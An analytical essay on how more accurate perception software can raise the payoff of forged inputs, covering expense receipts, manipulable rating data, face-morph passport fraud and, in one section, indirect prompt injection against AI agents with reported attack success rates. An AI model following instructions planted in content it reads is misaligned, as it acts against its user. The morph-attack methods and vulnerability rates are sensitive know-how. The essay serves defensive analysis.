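# When better perception makes a system easier to exploit through fabricated inputs

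## How accuracy can raise the payoff of forgery

Machine perception is the ability of software to extract the right content from an input, such as the identity of a person in a photograph, the total on a receipt or the information on a web page. Companies and public agencies now let such software make decisions that staff used to make, and it has become much more accurate. But people also forge photographs, receipts and web pages, and a system that reads genuine inputs more accurately will often read forged ones more accurately too. Whether this raises the payoff of forgery depends on what else changes when accuracy improves.

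A clerk who handles expense claims reads the total on each receipt, and the company pays it. She sometimes misreads a faded figure, but she has seen thousands of receipts and might notice one with the wrong typeface for a restaurant she knows. If the company replaces her with software that reads almost every receipt correctly, including faded ones, honest employees get their money sooner, but so do employees with forged receipts, unless something else in the new system checks for signs of forgery, as the clerk did.

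The clerk faced two questions, what the input contained and where it came from. Perception answers only the first. The second concerns authenticity, the property of coming from the claimed source and being unaltered since. The *authenticity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "the property that data originated from its purported source." For archivists, a record must also be free from tampering, according to the *authenticity* entry from InterPARES, a research project on preserving digital records. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, explains that a message can be readable but lack authenticity because nobody can verify the sender or because someone changed it on the way.

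Authenticity doesn't imply truth, either. A restaurant can issue a real receipt for a dinner that never took place, and the company that reimburses it still loses the money.

A fabricated input is one that someone made or altered so that a system will act on something false or unauthorised, such as an invented receipt or a genuine one with an extra digit. Provenance is a record of where an input came from and what people or programs did to it. It often includes a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check.

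### From a similarity score to a decision

Verification software decides whether a person's face or voice matches the identity they claim. At a border gate, for example, the software converts the passport photograph and a live camera picture into two templates, which are lists of numbers describing each face. It then computes a score, s, for how similar the templates are. The gate opens if s is at least T, a threshold the operator chose in advance.

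This produces two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score T or higher and are wrongly accepted. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below T. Raising T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so an operator who lets fewer strangers through also turns away more genuine travellers. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots the false match rate against the threshold so that operators can choose a setting that suits their security needs, and notes that the rate varies with ethnicity, age and sex. At the same false match rate, a more accurate system turns away fewer genuine travellers.

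A false match rate of 0.1% means that the system accepts one in a thousand comparisons between different people. These false matches occur between ordinary people who happen to look alike to the software. A forger creates the resemblance deliberately, so a low false match rate is weak evidence about how the system will handle forgeries.

Forgers can target the camera or the reference photograph. In a presentation attack, the forger shows the sensor a copy instead of the live person. *On the Influence of Ageing on Face Morph Attacks* (2020) lists prints, displays and silicone masks among the copies used. A face morph is a single photograph blended from two or more people so that each of them can match it. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* (2020) explains that an applicant can blend the photograph before submitting it for a passport. The gate camera later captures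 a real, live face, and the fabricated image is in the passport.

### Software that acts on what it reads

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. An AI agent goes further: it is a language model that reads outside material and takes actions with tools on a user's behalf, such as sending messages or running code. (Definitions vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concedes that the field has no agreed one, and settles on AI systems with tools for taking actions.)

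Agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the problem early on in *Not what you've signed up for* and attributed it to applications that blur the line between data and instructions. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the model receives both the request and the email as text, so text in the email can work as a command.

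Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which depends on whether they count attempts or scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, divided successes by attempts. Their public competition produced 8,648 successful attacks in roughly 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. Other studies report the share of test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal. If one of fifty attempts at a scenario succeeds, the success rate by attempts is 2%, but the second method counts the whole scenario as a success for the attacker. The share of scenarios may be more relevant when an attacker can easily retry.

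### The forger's expected gain

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied economic reasoning to crime, with an offender who weighs the likely takings against the risk of punishment. The payoff of forgery, meaning what a forger can expect to gain from one attempt after costs and the chance of being caught, fits the same mould:

gain = r(1 − d)V − c

Here r is the chance that the system reads the forgery as the forger intended, and d is the chance that a person or a program spots a forgery that the system has read that way. V is the value the victim hands over when the forgery works, and c is the cost of the attempt, which covers making the forgery and, as a simplification, the expected punishment.

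Suppose, for illustration, that V = 100, c = 5 and d = 0.5. If the system reads 60% of forgeries as intended (r = 0.60), the forger's expected gain is 0.60 × (1 − 0.5) × 100 − 5 = 25. If better software raises r to 0.98, the gain rises to 44, even though the checks catch the same share of forgeries as before. To bring the gain back down to 25, the owner would have to raise d to about 0.69.

That last number follows from a general rule. V and c cancel out, so to keep the forger's gain from rising, the share of forgeries that pass the checks must shrink by the same factor that r has grown, here from 50% to about 31%. Raising r from 0.60 to 0.98 adds 19 to the gain, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds only 0.5. Once a system reads nearly everything, better reading can add little more to a forger's profit.

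The closest published equation to this formula is in *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015), which sets a counterfeiter's profit equal to the share of notes that pass, times the number produced, times the face value, minus the cost of quality and a legal penalty. The equation has no separate r, which is unnecessary because a shopkeeper who fails to notice a fake $20 bill will still read it as $20. Software, by contrast, has misread inputs often enough for the errors to act as an accidental defence.

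That defence is easy to mistake for a real one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing planted instructions and found that models followed them in 3.9% of runs when the page arrived as plain text, against 0.2% when it arrived as a raw server response. In many of the runs where the attack failed, the model had produced no usable output. So people can attribute a low attack success rate to a high d when it actually comes from a low r, which the next upgrade may raise.

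### Three ways accuracy helps a forger, and one way it hurts

In the worked example, accuracy raises the payoff of forgery because the system reads the forged content correctly. A forged total, a planted sentence or an altered name reaches the decision intact, so r goes up.

Accuracy can also increase reliance, which is how much people act on a system's output without further checking. Reliance affects both d and V. If the company trusts its software enough to cut back on spot checks, d might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, raising the gain from 44 to about 64. If it then doubles the amount it pays automatically, V becomes 200 and the gain about 132. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate a real asymmetry, since r can't go above 1 and V has no such ceiling.

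Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a model and an experiment to study whether people check less when a system is better. In the model, a reviewer can spend effort C, between 0 and ½, to be sure of the right answer, and does so only when the machine's signal leaves the probability of a good candidate between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine puts more cases outside that range, so the reviewer checks fewer of them. This is sensible if nobody is causing the machine's mistakes deliberately, but it fails against a forger, who tries to produce inputs that look clear-cut.

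Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Recruiters whose AI was right about 85% of the time spent less time on each application, and followed the AI's advice more often, than recruiters whose AI was right about 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua also reports that the better AI led to worse judgements. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, because it only just meets the usual threshold for significance and, by Collins's calculation, the raw accuracy of the two groups was nearly the same, 74.4% against 75.4%. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. Those findings are the ones relevant to forgery, since d depends on whether anybody looks, although none of the applications in the study was designed to deceive.

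The wider evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information, is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the effect was weak or absent when experts did real tasks from their own work. Many of the positive results came from online workers with no stake in the task, and an accountant who is responsible for the books may well be more alert than those workers.

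But real work is repetitive. In Anthropic's own study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands in a stream of approval requests, while an automated check caught 89%. In Anthropic's earlier data on agent use, however, experienced users approved actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, yet they also interrupted the agent more often. Approving fewer steps by hand is a change in how people supervise, so d may fall by less than the approval figures suggest.

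Even a reviewer who keeps trying can do worse with better software, because the remaining mistakes are harder to catch. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites work by Clothier and colleagues in which more accurate face-search software gave examiners wrong candidates who were easier to mistake for the right person. The examiners made fewer correct selections when the right person was on the list and fewer correct rejections when that person was absent.

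Finally, accuracy helps a forger because it requires tolerance. A good face recognition system has to recognise someone who has aged, grown a beard or stood in bad light, so training teaches it to ignore such differences. Some of these differences may be the ones that would reveal a copy. *TetraLoss* (2024) calls one result of this kind the "morphing attack paradox": the better a face recognition system performs on genuine pairs, the more vulnerable it is to blended photographs.

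Better perception can also improve detection. A system may notice a wrong typeface or an out-of-place instruction, which raises d. Easily visible differences can greatly reduce counterfeiting. When Canada introduced multicoloured banknotes in the 1970s, the rate of counterfeits in circulation temporarily fell by 93% to 99%, depending on the denomination. Quercioli and Smith's model also partly eases the concern about reliance, because when checking becomes easier, people put less effort into it but still catch a larger share of fakes, and counterfeiting declines. However, that result assumes the improvement is in checking. Software trained only to read totals may get better at reading them for years without getting any better at noticing wrong typefaces.

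Greater capability also doesn't determine which effect is larger. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, small models were the most susceptible, at 4.2% of runs compared with 1.2% for large ones. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models tended to be easier to mislead when ranking documents. In *INFUSE* (2026), the attack success rate was 8.4% against OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4. The rate would rise and then fall like this if r improved first and d caught up later, but differences in training could explain the pattern equally well.

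### Acceptance, value and total harm

"Accuracy helps forgers" can mean that systems accept forgeries more often, that each accepted forgery pays more, or that total harm rises. In the formula, acceptance is r(1 − d) and the payment is V. The formula doesn't include total harm, which depends on how many people attempt forgery and includes what everyone else spends on checking.

Counterfeit money shows that the acceptance rate of forgeries can rise much faster than the number passed. According to Quercioli and Smith, the share of American counterfeits that made it into circulation rose about eightfold after 1970, from roughly 10% to 80%, as cheap digital printing arrived. Over the same period, the number of counterfeits passed, relative to the money in circulation, rose by only 75%.

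Harm can fall even as the value of a successful forgery rises. Relative to circulation, fakes of the 500-euro note turned up at less than a tenth of the rate for the 200-euro note. In Quercioli and Smith's account, counterfeiters put more quality into fakes of high notes, but the people receiving those notes increase their scrutiny by even more. With free entry, a positive expected gain also attracts new counterfeiters, and the extra fakes make people check harder until the profit disappears. The gain of 44 in the worked example is therefore better understood as an incentive to forge than as a forecast of losses.

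This self-correction requires someone who bears the loss and can respond to it. Bank tellers told Quercioli and Smith that they followed protocols and had no incentive to examine high-value notes more carefully. Software that applies one fixed check to every receipt is much like those tellers, unless its owner makes the check stricter for larger amounts.

The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test acceptance by running the same forgeries against a more accurate and a less accurate system at comparable settings. To assess value, they need to know what the owner lets the system decide before and after the upgrade. Total harm is the hardest to measure because it requires counting attempts and losses. Such a count exists for American banknotes because everyone who finds a counterfeit must hand it to the Secret Service. There is no comparable record of forged receipts that the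 software reads perfectly and the company pays.

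## Payments decided from data that people can alter

Economists and computer scientists have a theory of how heavily to rely on data that people can alter. It mostly concerns behaviour short of forgery, such as borrowers opening or closing accounts to improve a credit score. But it also covers how much a payment changes when the data change, which affects a forger's gain and isn't determined by how accurately the data are read. The theory can also be used to work out when a clearer view of the data leaves the payer worse off.

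### Publishing a rule that people can see

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their data. Contestant sees the rule and may then change the data, at a cost both players know. Jury wants the decision to be right for the original data. The paper's example is a school that considers how many books an applicant's family owns, because that number correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who hear about the rule can buy many books that nobody reads.

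In this model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a family gains 2 by getting in and will alter its data only if doing so costs less than 2. Suppose each book costs 0.02. A family will then buy up to 99 books but not 100. If the school wants the families that originally owned at least 100, it should require 199. A family with 100 books will buy the 99 it needs, while a family with 99 would need 100 more and won't buy them. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, although some parents have spent money on books only to get their children in.

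Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute such rules when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the value of the end state minus the value of the starting state, as with books. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that some changes would be costly for a spammer, such as removing a link to malware, which would defeat the message's purpose. Their algorithm beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were far from accurate and spammers gamed the system only a little.

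### How much weight a datum should carry

Moving the bar works less well when some people can alter their data more easily than others. The school then can't tell whether a high number comes from a good applicant or a skilled manipulator. Frankel and Kartik (2021) study this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. One of their examples is a sales platform that judges sellers by customer ratings, which some sellers inflate by paying for fake reviews.

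Suppose the platform pays each seller a bonus meant to match the seller's true quality. It first commits to a formula in which the bonus is a weight w times the rating, plus a constant. The sellers see the formula and decide how far to inflate their ratings. The platform then observes the ratings and pays according to the formula. Its loss is the square of the gap between the bonus and the seller's true quality, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

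In Frankel and Kartik's linear form, the data a seller produces are

rating = true quality + m × w × gaming ability

m stands for how easy the rating is to alter in general, and gaming ability for how much more or less a particular seller inflates it. The form follows from assuming that the cost of inflating a rating grows with the square of the amount added, so each point costs more than the last. Each extra point earns the seller w, so a seller stops when the next point would cost w. If the platform doubles this weight, every seller inflates twice as much.

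In an example with m = 1, true quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Before the bonus exists, nobody has a reason to inflate ratings, so they match quality perfectly. A platform that fits its formula to those ratings will choose a weight of 1. Sellers respond by inflating, and half of the variation in ratings now comes from gaming. Refitting the formula to the new ratings gives a weight of 0.5. Sellers then inflate less, the ratings become more informative, and the next refit gives 0.8. Further refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point because the formula is the best fit to the data it produces.

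Their main result is that the platform can do better by committing to a lower weight, which is 0.59 in the example. The platform's error has two parts. One arises because ratings are an imperfect guide to quality, and the other because the platform doesn't make the best use of the ratings. At the fixed point the second part is zero, its minimum, so a small cut in the weight barely increases it. But even a small cut reduces inflation and makes the ratings more informative, which lowers the first part. In the example, the mean squared error at a weight of 0.68 is 0.318, all of it from uninformative ratings. At 0.59 that part falls to 0.258, while underuse of the ratings adds 0.031, for a total of 0.289.

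A weight of 0.59 is hard for the platform to maintain because, once sellers have adjusted to it, an analyst who fits a regression to the new ratings will find that 0.74 predicts quality better. If the platform raises the weight, sellers respond again and the advantage disappears. Competition makes the lower weight harder to maintain, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and the lower weight as a possible aim of government intervention or collusion between firms.

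The advice to use less weight means less than the fixed point, but the best weight is not always below the naive weight of 1. Unscrupulous sellers may also make worse products, so that gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated. The worst sellers then inflate their ratings the most, which narrows the differences between ratings, and the best weight can exceed 1 if manipulation is hard enough. The advice also reverses if the designer values gaming ability enough. A college might value it if students who prepare well for a test also do well in later courses, but a platform has no such reason to value skill at buying fake reviews. With m = 1 and no correlation, the advice reverses when gaming ability makes up about 38% of what the designer cares about.

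### What a clearer sensor changes

Frankel and Kartik's model has no measurement error. The extension below adds some, and neither it nor its arithmetic comes from their paper. Suppose the platform sees each rating through a sensor whose random noise has variance s. It might, for instance, use software that estimates customer satisfaction from written reviews and sometimes misreads them. Keep m = 1 and let average quality and average gaming ability be zero. The mean squared error is then

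error = (1 − w)² + w⁴ + s × w²

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences in quality, the second is the error from gaming, and the third is the error from noise. The gaming term contains the fourth power of the weight because the weight determines both how far sellers inflate their ratings and how much of that inflation ends up in the bonus.

A designer who ignores manipulation considers only the first and third terms and chooses w = 1/(1 + s). The table compares this designer with one who refits until the weight stops changing and with one who commits to the best weight in advance.

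| How the designer sets the weight | Weight, noisy sensor (s = 1) | Error | Weight, perfect sensor (s = 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the weight settles | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

With the noisy sensor, the three designers do about equally well. A perfect sensor nearly halves the error of the two who take manipulation into account, but the designer who ignores it has an error of 1.00, no better than paying every seller the same bonus. As noise falls from 1, this designer's error first falls slightly, to about 0.53 when s is near 0.59, and then rises. An organisation that upgrades in small steps could therefore see its first upgrades reduce the error and conclude that the next one will too.

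The error rises from 0.56 to 1.00 because the naive designer responds to the perfect sensor by doubling the weight on its reading, which leads sellers to manipulate more. If the designer had installed the sensor and left the weight at 0.5, the error would have fallen to 0.31. So in this model, clearer sensing harms only designers who set the weight as if nobody manipulated the data.

That conclusion assumes m stays fixed, but the technology that improves the sensor might also make ratings easier to fake, which would raise m. If m rises from 1 to 3 while the noise disappears, even the best committed weight, one third, gives an error of 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.54 the same designer had with the noisy sensor.

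### A field experiment in Kenya

The theory is of limited use unless people respond to such rules and researchers can estimate how much. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested both conditions with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that imitated digital credit, in which lenders decide who gets a loan based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so the app paid small rewards instead.

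The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls made and texts received. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, while in others the app offered them money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reports that the team also held focus groups on the best ways to alter each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. The team compared this to hiring friendly hackers to look for weaknesses.

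People responded to payment, but changed some behaviours much more than others. The number of texts they sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours, though this ratio is rough because the estimate for texts has a wide margin of error. As one would expect, texts were easier to alter than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to alter than incoming ones, which require somebody else's help. People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, such differences between people are the source of the lost information.

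Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to build a rule that accounts for manipulation, and compared it with a standard rule fitted to ordinary behaviour. Each rule predicted a characteristic such as income or intelligence from phone use, and participants were paid according to the prediction, up to 1,000 shillings (about $10). For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The manipulation-aware rule added slightly less for each call, 0.54 cents, and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It ignored incoming texts and gave some weight to evening texts, which participants had found harder to alter.

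Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. Others saw the whole formula and a calculator that showed what they could earn. When participants could see the formula, payments missed the right amount by an average of $4.64 under the standard rule and $4.13 under the manipulation-aware rule (root mean squared error across all characteristics). This 11% improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was in the same direction but far from significant.

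In the experiment, the standard rule had an error of $3.78 when the formula was hidden. Disclosing the formula raised the error by 23%, while disclosing it and switching to the manipulation-aware rule raised it by only 9.3%. But on the original, unmanipulated data, the standard rule was slightly more accurate, with an error of $3.66 against $3.74. A company that compared the two rules on past records would therefore pick the one that does worse once the formula is disclosed.

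Refitting the standard rule repeatedly, as many companies do, may not solve the problem. In one of the paper's simulations, the refitted rule never stopped alternating between heavy and light weight on the most easily altered behaviour. Each version looked accurate on the latest data, then failed when people responded to it. In another simulation, based on the Kenyan data, the refitted rule performed almost as well as the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, then got worse.

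The result supports the theory's predictions about direction better than its predictions about size. The researchers' model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the manipulation-aware rule was much closer, at $4.02 against $4.13. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that their method works by avoiding data that are easy to manipulate, and may not need precise estimates of how much people will manipulate them. Phone use was also a poor guide to income and intelligence, explaining only about 3% of the variation in each. The experiment didn't vary how accurately the app recorded behaviour, so it tests the argument for anticipating manipulation but not the effect of a more accurate sensor.

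### How far the theory carries over to forgery

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as behaviour that gives an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. Forgery is dishonest and against the rules, and the possible punishment adds to its cost. A larger difference between gaming and forgery is how their costs grow.

Frankel and Kartik assume that the effort of manipulation rises smoothly with its scale, so a slightly lower weight always produces slightly less manipulation. This was roughly true in Kenya, where behaviour changed about in proportion to the size of the reward, although people reacted less to penalties. A hundred extra phone calls take more effort than ten, but some tricks take almost the same effort at any scale. When the researchers asked outsiders to predict how participants would behave, one pointed out that if the app paid more per second than a call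 cost, two friends could leave a line open all day. Participants barely changed the average length of their calls, however, so people do not always use the tricks available to them.

A forged file is closer to the open phone line, because changing a 3 to an 8 on a receipt takes no more work than changing it to a 4. The school's remedy of raising the threshold fails here too. A family that lies about its books can claim 300 as easily as 200, so a higher threshold excludes only honest families.

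In the platform example, whether a lower weight makes the bonuses more accurate depends on the cost of fake reviews. Suppose that one seller in ten can buy a fixed package of fake reviews that raises the rating by 2, and that ratings are otherwise genuine and free of noise. The platform knows this and adjusts the constant in its formula to allow for the average inflation. If they all buy it, the best-fitting weight is 0.74, with an error of 0.26. If the package costs 0.2, buying it is profitable at any weight above 0.1. Cutting the weight to 0.6 then deters nobody and makes the bonuses less accurate, while cutting it to 0.1 stops the fraud but raises the error to 0.81. If the package costs 1.2, a weight of 0.6 makes it unprofitable, so all the buying stops and the error falls to 0.16.

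So when forgery is all-or-nothing, relying a little less on the data may achieve nothing, and relying much less is worthwhile only if forgery is fairly expensive. If forgery is cheap, the platform has no reason to go below the best-fitting weight. It should still fit its formula to data that include the forgeries, which the naive designer doesn't do, but it must then eventually learn the true quality of at least some sellers. A company that never discovers which of its receipts were forged can't fit its formula this way.

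Relying too little on data that people can alter can also lead to worse decisions. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment on markets whose prices serve as forecasts of future events. Managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

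The theory also assumes that people know the rule and that the designer knows roughly how hard it is for them to manipulate their data. In Kenya, hiding the formula helped prevent manipulation. Participants who knew only what the app was meant to predict changed their behaviour in the unrewarded direction more often than in the rewarded one, while those who saw the formula mostly moved in the rewarded direction. But ordinary phone users had little reason to spend months working out a hidden formula, whereas a professional fraudster may have more. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who studied a digital lender's loan approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. Knowing how hard manipulation is for the typical borrower would have been little help against one person posing as 30 borrowers.

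## Blended photographs in passports

In many countries, people who apply for a passport supply their own photograph. If the passport office accepts a face morph, which is a photograph that blends two people's faces, both people can travel on the same passport. In several tests, more accurate face recognition systems were more likely to accept morphs.

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) outlines the scheme. Someone who wants to travel under another name finds an accomplice, ideally one with a similar face. The accomplice applies for a passport with a photograph that blends their two faces. The officer approves the photograph because it plausibly resembles the applicant, and the accomplice then gives the passport to the traveler. The passport is genuine, so it passes checks on its printing and signed chip.

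The officer has little reason to be suspicious. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for passport and border agencies, Ngan and Grother (2025) point out that people easily recognise a blend of two faces they know, but a blend of two strangers looks like another stranger.

Some people have obtained passports with blended photographs. A German activist reportedly received one in 2018 with a photograph that combined his face with an Italian politician's, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem*. The article also describes a poll at a 2020 face recognition conference, in which 61% of respondents said their country or organisation had detected between one and ten morphs in five years, and 15% said more than 500. Nobody knows how many went undetected. According to Ngan and Grother,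 the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration checks.

### Why better recognition can admit a morph

Suppose a morph scores 0.5 against a live picture of either contributor. An old system sometimes gives two strangers 0.55, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.6 to keep false matches rare. The morph fails, but so do many honest travellers. A newer system separates strangers so well that they hardly ever score above 0.3. The operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, false matches stay as rare as before, and far fewer honest travellers have to see an officer. The morph still scores 0.5, so both contributors now get through.

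Real systems differ in how they score both morphs and strangers, but morphs tend to score well above strangers. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, plotted scores from four leading algorithms and found that the scores for morphs overlapped with those for genuine pairs. A significant percentage of morphs passed at a false match rate of 0.1%.

The operator in the example didn't have to lower the threshold. If nearly all honest travellers score above 0.7 on the new system, a threshold of 0.6 would reject the morph and still turn away fewer honest people than before. The ratings platform had a similar choice when it installed a perfect sensor, and it did harm only because it doubled the weight on the reading. But *TetraLoss* notes that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, recommends a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.1%, and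 that rate measures how often the system matches strangers, not how often it accepts morphs. An agency that resets its threshold this way after every upgrade uses all of the improvement to reject fewer honest travellers rather than to stop morphs.

### The morphing attack paradox

In 2020 NIST compared how face recognition algorithms handled ordinary and morphed photographs. Mei Ngan, the NIST computer scientist who presented the results, concluded that "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks", as Biometric Update reported. The algorithms most likely to reject morphs were also the most likely to reject genuine matches.

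In *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in four openly available systems and two commercial ones. They made morphs from pairs of people of the same sex and ethnicity and similar age, then compared each morph with other photographs of both contributors. Each system ran at a false match rate of 0.1%, which means it wrongly matched about one in 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs of different people. The table shows the four open systems' results for one type of morph, with pairs chosen at random within those limits on sex, ethnicity and age.

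| System | Genuine pairs rejected | Morphs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.4% | 72% |
| ArcFace | 5.1% | 27% |
| VGG-Face | 31.8% | 10% |
| DeepFace | 78.4% | about 1% |

(The last column comes from subtracting the genuine rejections from a combined error rate in the paper.)

The more accurate a system was, the more vulnerable it was to morphs. The two commercial systems were the most vulnerable, accepting most morphs nearly every time, even when the two contributors had been paired at random. Kessler and colleagues call this pattern the "morphing attack paradox", a phrase *TetraLoss* later used, and attribute it to the tolerance that good recognition requires.

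DeepFace's resistance is no use to a border agency, because it comes from rejecting almost four in five genuine pairs. Kessler and colleagues therefore also add the two error rates together. ArcFace does best, with a total of 0.32, while MagFace, the most accurate system, scores 0.72 and DeepFace 0.79. The sum weights both rates equally, but a gate may see thousands of honest travellers for every person with a morph, so an agency that cares mostly about queues would still buy MagFace.

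### Where the pattern breaks

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland tested whether the pattern holds for different kinds of morph. They used three collections of face photographs, FRLL, FERET and FRGC. Some of their morphs were blends, made by aligning two faces and averaging the pixels. For others, a neural network generated a new face intended to lie between the two originals.

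They measure the mated morph presentation match rate, the share of morph attacks that a system accepts. (NIST uses the same measure and counts a morph only if both contributors match it.) They too set each system's threshold at a false match rate of 0.1%. The table gives the results, in per cent, when the morph is the reference photograph, as in a passport. The accuracy figures come from a standard benchmark of ordinary photographs.

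| System | Benchmark accuracy | Blends, FRLL | Blends, FERET | Blends, FRGC | Generated, FRLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.63 | 83.3 | 41.1 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| ArcFace | 99.53 | 59.8 | 34.6 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| VGG-Face | 98.95 | 39.7 | 22.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Gabor (older, non-neural) | not given | 87.2 | 66.6 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that more accurate systems are more vulnerable, and FaceNet does accept more morphs than VGG-Face in every column of the table. FaceNet also accepts more blends than ArcFace in two collections, but ArcFace accepts more in FRGC and more of the generated morphs. The benchmark scores of FaceNet and ArcFace differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to establish which should be more vulnerable. On a further set of carefully retouched blends, ArcFace accepted 58.0% and the less accurate VGG-Face 65.7%, the opposite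 of what the paradox predicts.

The Gabor method is a bigger problem for the simple rule that less accurate systems accept fewer blends. It compares local texture without a neural network, and the researchers included it as a "classical" baseline, yet it accepted more blends than any of the neural systems on FRLL and FERET. The example with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3 assumed that both systems give the blend the same score. An older method may score blends higher than a modern one does, perhaps because a blend preserves texture from both faces, and then even a high threshold won't exclude them.

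The percentages also depend heavily on which photographs were used. FaceNet accepted twelve times as large a share of blends in FRLL as in FRGC, a much bigger difference than that between any two systems on the same photographs. FRLL had only 1,984 comparisons between strangers in this setting, so a false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to about two false matches, and a few unusual faces could have moved the threshold. FERET had over 400,000 such comparisons, so its percentages are more reliable.

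Generated morphs were weak in these tests, although they looked better than blends. The likely reason, according to Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022) in *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?*, is that a blend keeps original pixels from both people, while the generator may draw what amounts to a third person. When they used a generator designed to preserve both identities, the share of morphs that FaceNet accepted on FRLL rose from 5.9% to 47.2%, still well below the 83.3% for blends. Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Arc2Morph*, that a newer kind of generated morph was about as effective as blends, and sometimes more so.

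NIST's data also contain exceptions. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) plots the share of morphs each algorithm accepted against its miss rate (the share of genuine pairs it rejected), at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Most algorithms with low miss rates accepted many morphs, but one with a miss rate below 1% accepted only 24%, and another with a miss rate of 2.4% accepted 11%. An algorithm submitted as "morph resistant" accepted 4.8%, but it rejected 11.2% of genuine pairs, which is too many for a busy airport.

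### Spending accuracy on security

*TetraLoss* shows that developers can weaken the link between better face recognition and vulnerability to morphs by training a system on morphs. The researchers added a small network to existing face recognition systems and trained it to make morphs look less similar to the people whose photographs were blended. Their measure of error was the share of morphs accepted plus the share of genuine pairs rejected. For ArcFace, at a false match rate of 0.1%, this total fell from 0.76 to 0.28, and the modified system still rejected only about 1% of genuine pairs.

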